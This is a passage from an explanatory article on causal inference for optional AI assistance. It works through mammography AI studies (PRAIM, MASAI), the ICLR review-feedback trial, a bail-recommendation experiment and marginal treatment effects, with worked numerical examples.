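More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cancers would never have become dangerous. Radiologists found 1.4 of them per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without. For invasive cancer, the rates were 5.2 and 4.8, and the interval for the difference includes zero. So even a perfect adjustment would not show how much the women benefited.

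### Did the adjustment remove the bias?

Eisemann and colleagues write that their checks consistently showed the findings to be "both unbiased and robust". Adding the woman's age, screening round, breast density and the presence of a supervising radiologist to the propensity model left the estimate at 17.6%. Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of reader sets gave 19.0% (7.4% to 31.8%). Random subsets containing 80% of the data gave 17.4% on average. Inverse probability weighting gave similar results after the researchers dropped examinations with extreme scores, whichever cutoff they used.

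They also grouped examinations by reader set and tag and compared AI with control examinations within each group, again with results in line with the main one. This check addresses a weakness of the weights. Li and colleagues prove that overlap weights from a logistic regression exactly balance the averages of only the characteristics included in the model, and they advise adding combinations of characteristics. The combination of reader set and tag matters in PRAIM because only some radiologists sorted their work by tag. Weights can equalize the overall share of "normal" examinations between the AI and control groups while leaving it unequal within a reader set, and comparing examinations with the same tag within each set avoids that problem.

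None of this deals with factors that the study didn't record, and the placebo analysis can't rule them out. Eisemann and colleagues replaced the AI with a sham intervention that couldn't affect anything, kept the model's other assumptions, including the reading behaviour, and estimated the sham's effect. They got 0.8% (−9.9% to 11.6%) and took this to indicate that no confounding remained. But the interval is wide enough to allow for a bias of about 10% in either direction, which is more than half the size of the main result. A more serious problem is that a sham intervention reproduces only the selection that the researchers know about and build into it. If radiologists were also reacting to something else, the sham would not pick that up, and its estimated effect could still be close to zero. The simulations that the team used to choose overlap weighting have the same limitation, because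 they show only that the method works when radiologists select in the way the simulation assumes.

Everything therefore depends on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, which Li and colleagues write as

(Y0, Y1) ⊥ D | X

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among examinations by the same readers and with the same tag, the use of the AI viewer must be unrelated to the results that the examination would have with and without it. In particular, it must be unrelated to whether there is a cancer to find. No one can confirm this from the data, because half of the potential outcomes are missing. Good balance doesn't confirm it either. Li and colleagues reanalysed 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the heart, and balanced the averages of all 72 recorded characteristics exactly. They would have got the same perfect balance if the doctors had also been acting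 on a 73rd.

Eisemann and colleagues have a good argument that the assumption is roughly right in their case. The tag appears in the worklist before anyone opens the images, so a radiologist who sorts by tag has seen only the tag. They had to exclude only one examination because the safety net alert had appeared and the radiologist then submitted the report through the old software. But the alert appears only when the radiologist has judged the images unsuspicious. A radiologist who opened an examination in the AI viewer, noticed a worrying shadow and moved to the old viewer for its zoom would never trigger it. If the other reader also used the old viewer, the examination would count as a control.

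Even a little of this selection would matter. Suppose readers use the AI viewer for half of their examinations within one tag. If the AI has no effect but they use it for 54% of the examinations that contain a detectable cancer, the AI group's detection rate will be about 17% higher than the control group's (54/46 = 1.17), which is nearly the whole PRAIM result. If they instead use it for 46% of those examinations, because they read the worrying ones outside it, an observed increase of 17.6% corresponds to a true increase of about 38%.

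The published counts show possible signs of bias both for and against the AI. Among examinations with the "normal" tag, radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group and 25 in the smaller control group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36. The tag may have led readers to miss some cancers, or readers who noticed something may have moved the examination to the old viewer. With so few cancers, the gap could also be due to chance or differences between readers. Among examinations without the tag, 3.7% of those in the AI group had a score high enough for the safety net, against 3.3% in the control group. That imbalance favors the AI, and the main model does not adjust for it because it distinguishes only "normal" from "not normal". If a quarter of these high-scoring examinations contained a cancer, the imbalance would add roughly 0.4 cancers per 1,000 women to the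 AI group's rate. Adjusting for reader set may already remove some or all of this effect. The anonymized data are public, so an outside analyst could investigate further.

One piece of evidence doesn't depend on comparing the two groups. In the AI group, radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 safety net alerts, and 204 of the women concerned turned out to have breast cancer. Some of these cancers might have been found without the alerts, because the other reader might have flagged them and a radiologist who knows that a safety net exists may read less carefully the first time. Eisemann and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. But hidden selection can't easily explain why a radiologist reversed a judgement on the same images a moment later. The 204 cancers come to 0.8 per 1,000 women, not far below the adjusted difference of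 1.0, so it seems likely that the AI viewer helped these radiologists find more cancers. The size of the increase is less certain than the interval of 5.7% to 30.8% suggests, because that interval allows for chance but not for hidden selection.

The vendor's role is another reason for an outside check. Vara funded PRAIM and helped design it, collect and interpret the data, and write the paper. Eisemann and colleagues disclose that three of the authors are Vara employees with stock options, and that five others took part as radiologists and are Vara customers. Science News' *AI helps doctors detect more breast cancer in the largest real-world study* identifies one of the three employees, Stefan Bunk, as a cofounder of Vara. Two researchers at the University of Lübeck did the statistical analysis, Vara employees reviewed it, and the team published its code. This doesn't show that the result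 is wrong, but it matters that the team chose its final method after the original plan had failed, because researchers have room for judgement at that point.

### A randomized trial of a different use of AI

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists, so the radiologists did not choose when to use AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women assigned this way. Because assignment was random, the two groups should be alike in everything that might affect the outcome, whether or not anyone recorded it.

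The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning a cancer that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, and it did. It didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1. Screening caught a larger share of cancers with AI (80.5%) than without (73.8%), and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

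PRAIM can't yet report on interval cancers, which take two to three years of follow-up, but it can be compared with MASAI on the number of cancers found at screening. According to Nordic Life Science's *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening*, MASAI found 29% more with AI. That is within PRAIM's confidence interval and makes a real benefit in Germany more believable. It doesn't show that the German adjustment worked, because the two studies tested different things. In MASAI, as Lund University explains, an AI risk score determined whether one radiologist or two would read a woman's mammograms, and the AI also marked suspicious findings. In PRAIM, two radiologists read every examination, and the AI pointed to a suspicious region only after a reader had passed over it. The Swedish women were aged 40 to 74, a wider range than in Germany. MASAI's result is also an average over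 all the women in the trial, while PRAIM's estimate gives more weight to examinations by readers who used both viewers.

PRAIM and MASAI differ in so many ways that the true effect in PRAIM could be 8% or 28% without contradicting MASAI. To check the adjustment itself, researchers would have to randomly assign the Vara viewer to the same radiologists, for the same kinds of examination, and see whether they got 17.6% again.

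## What does a randomized offer show when overseers may decline it?

Researchers often can't make overseers use a tool, but they can randomly choose who is offered it. Apart from chance, any difference in results between the offered group and the control group is then an effect of the offer, even if most people decline. This is called the intention-to-treat (ITT) effect.

Researchers lose the benefit of randomization when they single out the overseers who accepted the offer. Overseers choose whether to accept, so comparing users with non-users within the offered group has the same selection bias as it would in an ordinary optional rollout. Comparing users with the whole control group doesn't fix this, because the control group includes people who would have declined.

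The running example shows how much these figures can differ. Suppose researchers offer the tool to a random half of the reviewers, and the other half cannot get it. The columns show the same two ways of choosing as before, by gains (A and B) and by confidence (A and C).

| | A and B accept | A and C accept |
|---|---|---|
| Offered group's average | 78.5 | 68 |
| Control group's average | 67 | 67 |
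| Effect of the offer (ITT) | +11.5 | +1 |
| Take-up in the offered group | 70% | 70% |
| ITT divided by take-up | +16.4 | +1.4 |
| Users minus non-users, offered group only | −2.1 | +25.7 |
| Users minus the whole control group | +10.9 | +8.7 |

### From the offer to the tool

When A and B accept, the offer raises the average catch rate by 11.5 points. The 30% of offered reviewers who never use the tool do as well as they would have done in the control group, so the whole increase comes from the other 70%. Their average gain, the ATT, is 11.5 / 0.7 = 16.4 points.

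Randomizing the offer also lets us calculate how the tool's users would have done without it, which we can't do with an optional rollout. Decliners in the offered group catch 80% of the errors unaided. The control group contains the same share of would-be decliners (30%) and catches 67% of the errors on average, so its would-be users must average (67 − 0.3 × 80) / 0.7 = 61.4%. The trial can't give the ATU or the ATE, because we don't observe how the decliners would have done with the tool.

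The general version allows for people in the control group who find the tool elsewhere. Let D(1) be 1 if a reviewer would use the tool when offered it and 0 if not, and let D(0) be the same for a reviewer without the offer. If the offer matters only through use, a reviewer's result is Y0 + D(1) × (Y1 − Y0) with the offer and Y0 + D(0) × (Y1 − Y0) without it. Subtracting and averaging gives

ITT = E[(D(1) − D(0)) × (Y1 − Y0)]

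For people who would use the tool either way, or neither way, D(1) − D(0) is 0 and they drop out. For compliers, who use the tool only if offered it, it is 1. For defiers, who use it only if *not* offered it, it is −1. If there are no defiers, the ITT is the share of compliers multiplied by their average effect. The share of compliers is also the difference in take-up between the two groups, so

LATE = E[Y1 − Y0 | complier] = ITT / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

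When the control group can't get the tool, D(0) is 0 for everyone. The compliers are then the people who use the tool when offered it, and the LATE equals the ATT.

Dividing the ITT by take-up requires some compliers and relies on three assumptions. The first is that the offer was random, which the researchers control. The second is the exclusion restriction, which holds that the offer affects results only through use of the tool. Suppose the message offering a critique model also reminds reviewers that someone may check their work, and everyone who gets it catches 2 points more, whether or not they use the tool. The ITT in the first column becomes 13.5, and the division gives 19.3 points instead of 16.4. The ITT is still a correct estimate of the offer's effect, but the LATE estimate now wrongly includes the reminder's effect in the tool's.

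The last assumption is that there are no defiers, meaning reviewers who would use AI only if they weren't offered it. For example, a reviewer who quietly uses an outside chatbot might stop using AI after the organization offers an official chatbot that logs every exchange. If 40% of reviewers are compliers who gain 10 points from AI help and 20% are defiers who gain 20, the ITT is 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, although the help benefits both groups.

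Leakage into the control group is more common than defiance. If type B reviewers get the tool whether or not they receive the offer, the control group's average rises to 74.5 and the ITT falls to 4. Take-up is 70% in the offered group and 30% in the control group, so the LATE is 4 / 0.4 = 10 points. That is correct for type A, the only compliers left, but it leaves out the 25 points that type B reviewers gain. Even a ban may not prevent leakage. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under a no-LLM policy at the machine learning conference ICML admitted using one. Because the LATE covers only compliers, applying it to anyone else requires knowing how effects vary with willingness to use the tool.

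Dividing the effect of access by the change in use also magnifies any bias in the access estimate. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an AI tool that writes cover letters on the job platform Freelancer.com. Access to the tool made letters more closely tailored to the job advertisement by 0.16 standard deviations, and using it did so by an estimated 1.31. The ratio implies that access raised use by about 12 percentage points, so any bias in the access estimate grows about eightfold. Bias is a concern here because access came with certain paid memberships and was not randomly assigned. Cui and colleagues compared changes over time between workers with and without access. If paying members' letters had improved by an extra 0.02 standard deviations for an unrelated reason, the estimated effect of use would be about 0.16 standard deviations too high.

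### Feedback on 20,000 reviews

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a large-scale randomized offer in ICLR's 2025 review round. The Review Feedback Agent, a chain of five language model calls, reads a submitted review alongside the paper and looks for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the agent posted suggestions that only the reviewer and the program chairs could see. It did not propose new criticisms or have access to the reviewer's scores, and the reviewer could ignore its suggestions.

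Thakkar and colleagues randomized papers first and then reviews. For a third of the papers, no reviews were eligible for feedback; for another third, a random half were; for the rest, all were. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The agent sent feedback on 18,946 reviews in the feedback group. It judged 2,692 others good enough already, and in 829 cases its suggestions failed automatic quality checks. The reviews that got no feedback made up 15.7% of the feedback group. The researchers give the figure as 7.9%, which is a share of all reviews at the conference. They rightly kept these reviews in the feedback group, because the agent had screened them out by quality and nobody had screened the control group the same way.

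Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. This comparison is only nearly randomized, because the 26.6% excludes reviews in the feedback group that needed no feedback. If reviewers revised those at the control group's rate, the revision rate for the whole feedback group was about 24%, and the offer raised revision by about 14.5 percentage points instead of 17.

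The other results fall into two kinds.

| Outcome | Figures | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review | 21 against 7 | Randomized |
| Length of authors' rebuttal, in words | 855 against 807 | Randomized |
| Length of reviewer's reply, in words | 116 against 110 | Randomized |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% against 30.8% (not significant) | Randomized |
| Words added to the review | 80 against 2 | Revisers and non-revisers |
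| Length of authors' rebuttal, in words | 896 against 840 | Revisers and non-revisers |
| Length of reviewer's reply, in words | 129 against 115 | Revisers and non-revisers |
| Preferred version of the review | Revised one, 89% of the time | Before and after, for chosen revisions |

The randomized comparison provides solid evidence of modest effects. Assignment to the feedback group made reviews 14 words longer on average and the authors' replies 48 words longer. Average scores didn't change significantly.

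Revisers differ from non-revisers in ways that have nothing to do with the feedback. People who submitted early were more likely to revise, and Thakkar and colleagues suggest that they may be better organized and more engaged. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters for review length. If "revising after feedback" counts as using the tool, the control group can't use it, so the LATE is also the ATT. In the feedback group, 5,031 of 22,467 reviews (22.4%) were revised. Dividing the 14-word average difference between the groups by 0.224 gives an effect of about 63 words. The gap between revisers and non-revisers is 78 words, so selection accounts for about 15 of them. Some of the revisers in the feedback group would have revised anyway, as 9.4% of the control group did. The exclusion restriction is easy to accept for this outcome, since a review that nobody edits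 can't get longer. It would fail only if the feedback discouraged people who would otherwise have revised.

The 89% figure is the only direct evidence on quality, and it is weaker than it looks. Two AI researchers compared the first and final versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. All 100 came from reviewers who had revised and had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions. Nobody rated the control group's revisions, which may well have been improvements too. The conference's blog post, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (Zou and Thakkar), omits the restriction and states that feedback improved quality in 89% of cases. The experiment could have measured the offer's effect on quality by having raters judge a random sample of final reviews from each of its existing randomized groups, revised or not.

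### Can feedback work without a revision?

If feedback affected the authors' rebuttals only through revisions, the same division implies that each revision added 48 / 0.224, or about 214 words, to the rebuttal. That is a lot for an edit that lengthened the review by about 63 words. Rebuttals to reviews that received feedback but were not revised averaged 840 words, also more than the control group's 807. Authors never saw the feedback, so they can't have been reacting to it directly.

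One explanation is that the feedback changed how reviewers took part in the later discussion, even when they didn't change their reviews. Another is that feedback on a paper's other reviews affected the rebuttals. Two-thirds of the reviews in the feedback group belonged to papers on which every review was eligible, and authors facing several sharper reviews may write more in answer to all of them. Thakkar and colleagues' design could help test this second explanation. If it is right, the unselected reviews in the half-and-half papers should draw longer rebuttals than reviews of papers with no feedback. The difference could also be partly chance, because some authors write long answers to every reviewer, and any test that treats reviews of the same paper as independent will make the difference look more certain than it is.

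Interviews make the first explanation plausible. For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 ICLR 2025 reviewers and interviewed nine. One reviewer called the suggestions very general but said they were helpful "for me to rethink my review". If use means revising, a reviewer who rethinks a criticism but leaves the text unchanged counts as a non-user. That reviewer may still answer the paper's authors differently three weeks later.

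Feedback on one review can also affect the next. The study randomized papers and reviews, not reviewers, and one interviewee mentioned having three or four papers to review. A reviewer with three papers had about a 75% chance of having reviews in both groups. Someone who learned from the agent to name specific baselines might do so unprompted in a control review. That would improve the control reviews and reduce the measured effect of the offer. The count of words added would not include this improvement, since it covers only changes made after the first version.

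Most of the reasons reviewers gave for ignoring the feedback concerned its value. They found it generic, thought their comments were already clear enough, or objected that it dealt with wording when the hard part of reviewing is judging the work. One read it, didn't find it very constructive and lost interest. Others mentioned laziness or felt that the job was over: "Once I've finished writing, I won't go back and revise again". A reviewer whose comments were already specific probably lost little by declining, but a tired one with vague comments may have lost a lot. The trial's ATT covers neither. More experienced reviewers revised less often (a correlation of −0.30, p = 0.037), but this was the only significant correlation of several Chen and colleagues tested, so it may not replicate.

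The survey also has a selection problem. Chen and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, social media and flyers at the conference, and accepted only people who said they had used the feedback tool. Of their respondents, 56.9% had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial. The sample probably excludes reviewers who deleted the notification unread, and they may be a large share of those who declined.

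### An offer with three conditions

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, designed an experiment for 2026 in which reviewers can consult a language model while they work instead of getting comments afterwards. For each paper, the organizers randomly assign a participating reviewer to one of three conditions: no assistance, an optional chat with a language model and minimal guidance on how to use it, or the same optional chat with more structured guidance. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, assess the reviews without knowing which condition each reviewer was in.

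This design addresses two weaknesses of the ICLR trial. The area chairs assess review quality blind in all three randomized groups, not only among reviewers who took the help. The system also logs every exchange with the model, so the researchers can calculate take-up properly, distinguishing reviewers who never opened it from those who asked a single question. Comparing the two assisted conditions shows whether guidance changes how many reviewers use the model or what they get from it. The guidance makes a LATE harder to interpret, though. If reading it helps people write better reviews even without consulting the model, the exclusion restriction fails in the structured condition.

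Reviewers take part only if they consent, and they review only papers whose authors have also consented. Random assignment happens after consent, so the three conditions remain comparable, but the results describe only people who agreed to take part. Reviewers who object to AI in peer review will mostly stay out, as will authors who don't want a model to read their unpublished work. A larger share of reviewers will probably use the tool than if the conference gave it to everyone. The effect could be larger if enthusiasts use the model well, or smaller if they can already manage without it.

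The unassisted condition depends on reviewers following NeurIPS's confidentiality rule, which forbids them to share submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs". A reviewer who is assigned no assistance but pastes the paper into a chatbot anyway would shrink the difference between the conditions, and the log wouldn't show it. NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results yet.

### Advice that a judge can disregard

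In the bail experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge could disregard the tool but couldn't refuse to receive it. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores an arrested person's risk from age and criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated the effect of providing the recommendation in randomly chosen cases on how often the judge decided wrongly, without having to define what it means to "use" a recommendation.

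Even with random assignment, wrong decisions are hard to count. We can see the error when the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also arises when an overseer blocks an AI agent's action, because no one learns whether the action would have done harm.

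Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the *difference* in errors between the two groups is still measurable. Suppose each group has 100 cases. Without recommendations, the judge releases 70 people on signature bonds, of whom 14 commit a new crime and 56 don't. With recommendations, the judge releases 66, of whom 12 do and 54 don't. Errors of leniency therefore fall from 14 to 12. Let N be the number of people in each group who would have committed no new crime if released on a signature bond. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Errors of harshness are N − 56 without recommendations and N − 54 with them, an increase of 2 whatever N is. The total number of errors in this example doesn't change, so whether the recommendations are worth having depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a new crime. The method lets the analyst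 set that weight.

The argument depends on a version of the exclusion restriction, which says that the recommendation affects the arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if the judge told people their risk scores and this changed their behaviour. The argument also depends on recommendations in earlier cases not influencing later decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse only first arrests to make this second assumption more credible, although a judge could still learn from one person's score how to assess the next person.

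In interim data on 1,891 cases, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The team also compared the judge with the algorithm acting alone, although the algorithm decided no cases in the trial. Because they knew what it recommended in every case, they could put limits on how many errors it would have made. It would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who didn't need it.

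These results can't rule out a small benefit from providing the recommendations. If the recommendations never pushed the judge away from the algorithm's advice (the no-defiers assumption again), the 5.6-point rise in agreement means they changed about 5.6% of decisions, so the error rate could have risen or fallen by at most 5.6 points. A trial of this size could easily miss an improvement of one or two points, even though a fair share of the changed decisions would have to be better for the error rate to fall that much.

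## How does a tool's effect change with willingness to use it?

A trial with a single offer measures the average effect on the reviewers who use the tool because of that offer. A bonus or pressure from a manager would lead others to use it too, and they might gain more or less from it than the first group. To predict the tool's effect as use spreads, an evaluator needs to know the effect at each level of reluctance, which economists call the marginal treatment effect (MTE).

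### Ranking reviewers by reluctance

A reviewer's resistance, U, is their rank among all reviewers on a scale from 0 (most eager to use the tool) to 1 (most reluctant), so a reviewer with U = 0.3 is more reluctant than 30% of the others. Nobody observes U, which combines everything unrecorded that makes a person less inclined to use the tool, such as habit, distrust, time pressure or confidence in their own judgement.

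Encouragement determines how far along the line use extends. Let p(Z) be the probability that a reviewer who receives encouragement Z uses the tool. The reviewer's choice is then

D = 1 if p(Z) ≥ U, and D = 0 otherwise

If a reminder produces take-up of 30%, the users are the reviewers with U up to 0.3. If a bonus raises take-up to 50%, those reviewers continue to use the tool and the ones between 0.3 and 0.5 join them. The marginal treatment effect is the average effect among reviewers at one place in the line:

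MTE(u) = E[Y1 − Y0 | U = u]

Cornelissen and colleagues trace the idea to Björklund and Moffitt, who in 1987 defined a "marginal gain" for people who would enter or leave treatment if its cost changed slightly. Björklund and Moffitt assumed that the unobserved factors follow bell curves. Starting in 1999, Heckman and Vytlacil redefined the MTE in terms of the probability of treatment and showed how to estimate it without that assumption.

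Vytlacil (2002), in *Independence, Monotonicity, and Latent Index Models*, showed that assuming people can be ranked by willingness to use a tool, in an order that stays the same at every level of encouragement, is equivalent to the assumptions behind the LATE, namely that encouragement is random, affects results only through use, and never puts anyone off the tool. If stronger encouragement never makes anyone stop using the tool, the users at each level include everyone who used it at the level below, and the order in which people start using it gives the ranking.

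The ranking is specific to a particular tool and setting, and it also depends on which variables the researchers include in their model. If they add years of experience, U becomes a reviewer's reluctance compared with equally experienced colleagues, and the MTE curve may change shape.

### The slope of the outcome curve

Suppose a tool brings every reviewer to a catch rate of 72%. Without it, catch rates rise steadily with resistance, from 52% for the most eager reviewer to 82% for the most reluctant, because the weakest reviewers are the keenest to have help. Then

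MTE(u) = 72 − (52 + 30u) = 20 − 30u

The most eager reviewer gains 20 points and the most reluctant loses 10. The effect is zero at U = 2/3. When take-up is p, everyone with resistance up to p uses the tool, and the average catch rate of all reviewers, including non-users, rises by

∫₀ᵖ (20 − 30u) du = 20p − 15p²

Suppose researchers randomly assign reviewers to five groups. They give one group no access to the tool and encourage the other four to use it, each more strongly than the last.

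| Take-up | Average catch rate | Gain over no access | LATE compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67 | 0 | |
| 30% | 71.65 | 4.65 | +15.5 |
| 50% | 73.25 | 6.25 | +8 |
| 70% | 73.65 | 6.65 | +2 |
| 90% | 72.85 | 5.85 | −4 |

Going from 30% to 50%, for example, the LATE is (6.25 − 4.65) / 0.2 = 8, which is the average of the MTE between those two points. With smaller steps in take-up, the ratio becomes the slope of the outcome curve, and

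slope of E[Y | p] = MTE(p)

This holds because when take-up rises slightly above p, the only reviewers who start using the tool are those whose resistance is close to p. The overall average changes by the share of reviewers who start multiplied by their average effect, so dividing the change by that share gives their average effect.

In this example, the average catch rate peaks when two thirds of reviewers use the tool. When 90% use it, users still gain 6.5 points on average (5.85 / 0.9), but the last reviewers to adopt the tool do worse with it than without it. Reporting only the average effect on users would hide this harm.

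The usual instrumental variables estimate would also miss it. Cornelissen and colleagues describe that estimate as fitting a single straight line through points like those in the table. With groups of equal size, the line has a slope of about 6.6, which doesn't show that the effect ranges from 15.5 in the first step to −4 in the last. Mogstad and Torgovitsky (2024), in *Instrumental Variables with Unobserved Heterogeneity in Treatment Effects*, note that researchers often still use such estimators even though the estimators were designed for effects that are the same for everyone.

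Heckman and Vytlacil's method, called local instrumental variables, estimates the whole marginal treatment effect (MTE) curve. Researchers estimate each reviewer's probability of using the tool, fit a flexible curve of outcomes against that probability, and calculate its slope at each point, which is the MTE there. Ideally they would do this separately for every kind of reviewer, but that requires take-up to vary from nearly 0 to nearly 100% within each kind. They usually assume instead that recorded characteristics move the MTE curve up or down without changing its shape, which lets them pool all reviewers.

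Estimating how a tool's effect changes with willingness to use it takes far more data than estimating its average effect. With 400 reviewers in each group and a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimated LATE between 50% and 70% take-up would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The true value is 2 points, so the estimate could easily have the wrong sign. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 4,800 reviewers per group.

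### From the curve to an average

The averages from earlier sections are all weighted averages of the MTE curve:

average effect = ∫₀¹ MTE(u) × w(u) du

where the weights w(u) determine how much each level of resistance counts. If every reviewer receives the same encouragement and half of them use the tool, the example gives these values:

| Average | Reviewers who count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ATE | Everyone, equally | +5 |
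| ATT | Resistance up to 0.5 | +12.5 |
| ATU | Resistance above 0.5 | −2.5 |
| LATE of raising take-up from 50% to 70% | Resistance from 0.5 to 0.7 | +2 |

Where encouragement differs between reviewers, the weights for the ATT and ATU depend on how it is distributed:

w(u) for the ATT = P(p(Z) ≥ u) / E[p(Z)]

w(u) for the ATU = P(p(Z) < u) / (1 − E[p(Z)])

Eager reviewers count most in the ATT because they use the tool even when nobody pushes them to.

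An organization planning a specific change needs another average, the policy-relevant treatment effect (PRTE). This is the change in the average result divided by the change in take-up:

PRTE = (E[Y*] − E[Y]) / (E[D*] − E[D])

where the asterisks mark results and use under the new policy. Mogstad, Santos and Torgovitsky (2018), in *Using Instrumental Variables for Inference About Policy Relevant Treatment Parameters*, give its weights as

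w(u) for the PRTE = (P(p* ≥ u) − P(p ≥ u)) / (E[p*] − E[p])

where p and p* are reviewers' probabilities of use under the old and new policies. A level of resistance therefore counts according to how many reviewers at that level the policy moves. The formula assumes that the policy changes who uses the tool without changing what the tool does for them.

To see how much the policy matters, suppose take-up is 30% in half of a company's teams and 70% in the other half. The teams are the same size and have the same mix of reviewers, but some managers promote the tool harder. Any one of three campaigns would raise company-wide take-up from 50% to 60%.

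| Campaign | Low-use teams | High-use teams | Gain per additional user (PRTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the tool only in low-use teams | 30% to 50% | 70%, unchanged | +8 |
| Add 10 percentage points in every team | 30% to 40% | 70% to 80% | +3.5 |
| Raise take-up by a fifth in every team | 30% to 36% | 70% to 84% | +0.9 |

The tool and the number of additional users are the same in all three rows. The last campaign achieves little because most of its new users come from teams where only reluctant reviewers are left to persuade. If the campaign is exactly the encouragement that researchers randomized, the PRTE equals the LATE, so they need the curve only to predict the effect of a campaign they haven't tried.

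### College students and young children

In a study of American men, those most eager to attend college gained the most from it. Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil (2010), in *Estimating Marginal Returns to Education*, compared the wages of 1,747 white men around age 30 with and without any college education. To estimate the effect of college, they used differences in attendance associated with four local conditions when the men were teenagers: whether the county had a college, tuition, wages and unemployment. They assumed that, after adjusting for test scores, family background and long-run local conditions, these factors affected later wages only through college.

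In the version of the model that assumes normal distributions, each year of college raised wages by 28.8% for the men most inclined to attend and lowered them by 15.6% for the least inclined. The average return was 14.3% for those who attended, about zero for those who did not, and 6.7% overall. In a more flexible version, returns were also lower for men less inclined to attend, although the evidence was weaker (p = 0.052 in a joint test of whether returns were the same at all levels of inclination).

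In the flexible version, the return also depended on how college attendance was expanded. Adding the same number of percentage points to everyone's probability of attending gave a return of 8.7% per year of college for the additional students. Raising everyone's probability by the same proportion gave 1.5%, because it mostly affects groups in which nearly all the willing students already attend. The lower estimate has a standard error of 5.9 percentage points and is compatible with a return above 10%, so it is too imprecise to support Carneiro and colleagues' conclusion that "too many people go to college".

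*Who Benefits from Universal Child Care?* (Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite pattern in German child care. The study used a 1990s reform that entitled every child to a subsidized half-day place from age three. New places opened at different times in different municipalities, and the share of children who attended for at least three years rose from 41% to 67%. The researchers had results for 135,906 children from a compulsory school-readiness examination by a paediatrician.

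The children least likely to attend early benefited the most. In their guide to the method, Cornelissen and colleagues report that early attendance would have raised the share ready for school by 17.3 percentage points among children who did not attend early. The estimate for those who did was −5.1 points, not significantly different from zero. Children did about equally well after attending, whatever their resistance, but more resistant children did much worse if they stayed at home.

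The tool in the running example also brings everyone to the same level, but its curve falls because the people who do worst unaided are the most eager to use it. If the strongest reviewers were the most eager instead, unaided catch rates would fall from 82% for the most eager to 52% for the least eager, and the MTE would be −10 + 30u. The ATE would still be 5, but at 50% take-up the ATT would be −2.5 and the ATU 12.5. A tool's average effect therefore doesn't determine which way the curve slopes.

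Cornelissen and colleagues suggest that the people who would gain most from a treatment may not be the most likely to receive it when someone else makes the decision. Parents consider their own careers as well as the child's development, and child care centres gave priority to children whose mothers worked. Similarly, a reviewer bears the effort of using a tool, while much of the benefit from catching an error goes to whoever relies on the work. This gives some reason to doubt that the reviewers who choose a tool are the ones whose work it improves most, but evaluators have to measure how any given tool's effect changes with willingness to use it.

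### Creating different levels of encouragement

An oversight study could deliberately vary how much it encourages overseers to use a tool, instead of relying on tuition fees or a child care reform. The NeurIPS peer review experiment comes close, since its two assisted groups get different amounts of guidance, but that guidance could also affect reviews directly, not only by changing tool use. Other ways to vary encouragement, such as bonuses, delays and default settings, have a similar problem.

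Researchers could offer reviewers a bonus of $0, $2, $5 or $10 for each case in which they use a critique model. Take-up should rise with the bonus. However, a well-paid reviewer may also read more carefully, which would improve results even without the tool. Paying the other groups a comparable flat sum would reduce this problem. A reviewer might also open the tool to collect the money and ignore its comments, so "use" would mean something different at $10 than at $0. Researchers can detect some of this by logging, for example, whether the reviewer scrolled through the comments.

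The tool could become available immediately for some reviewers and after five, ten or twenty minutes for others. Longer waits should reduce take-up because some reviewers will finish before the tool opens. But the wait also gives reviewers time to form their own view, which may make the tool's comments more useful or less likely to mislead them. Cornelissen and colleagues point out that the exclusion restriction fails if the effect of a treatment depends on the encouragement, and the resulting errors can be large. Suppose 70% of reviewers use the tool when it opens immediately and each gains 5 points, while 50% use it after a delay and each gains 8. The average gain across all reviewers is 3.5 points without the delay and 4 with it. Dividing the difference in average gain by the difference in take-up gives (3.5 − 4) / (0.7 − 0.5) = −2.5, a negative estimate even though the tool helps everyone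 who uses it.

The review software could show the tool's comments by default to some reviewers and hide them behind a button for others. Showing comments by default can easily produce high take-up, but it makes use harder to distinguish from non-use. A reviewer who reads two comments and closes the panel may count as a non-user even though those comments affected the review. The default can also suggest that the organization trusts the tool, which might make reviewers less critical of its comments.

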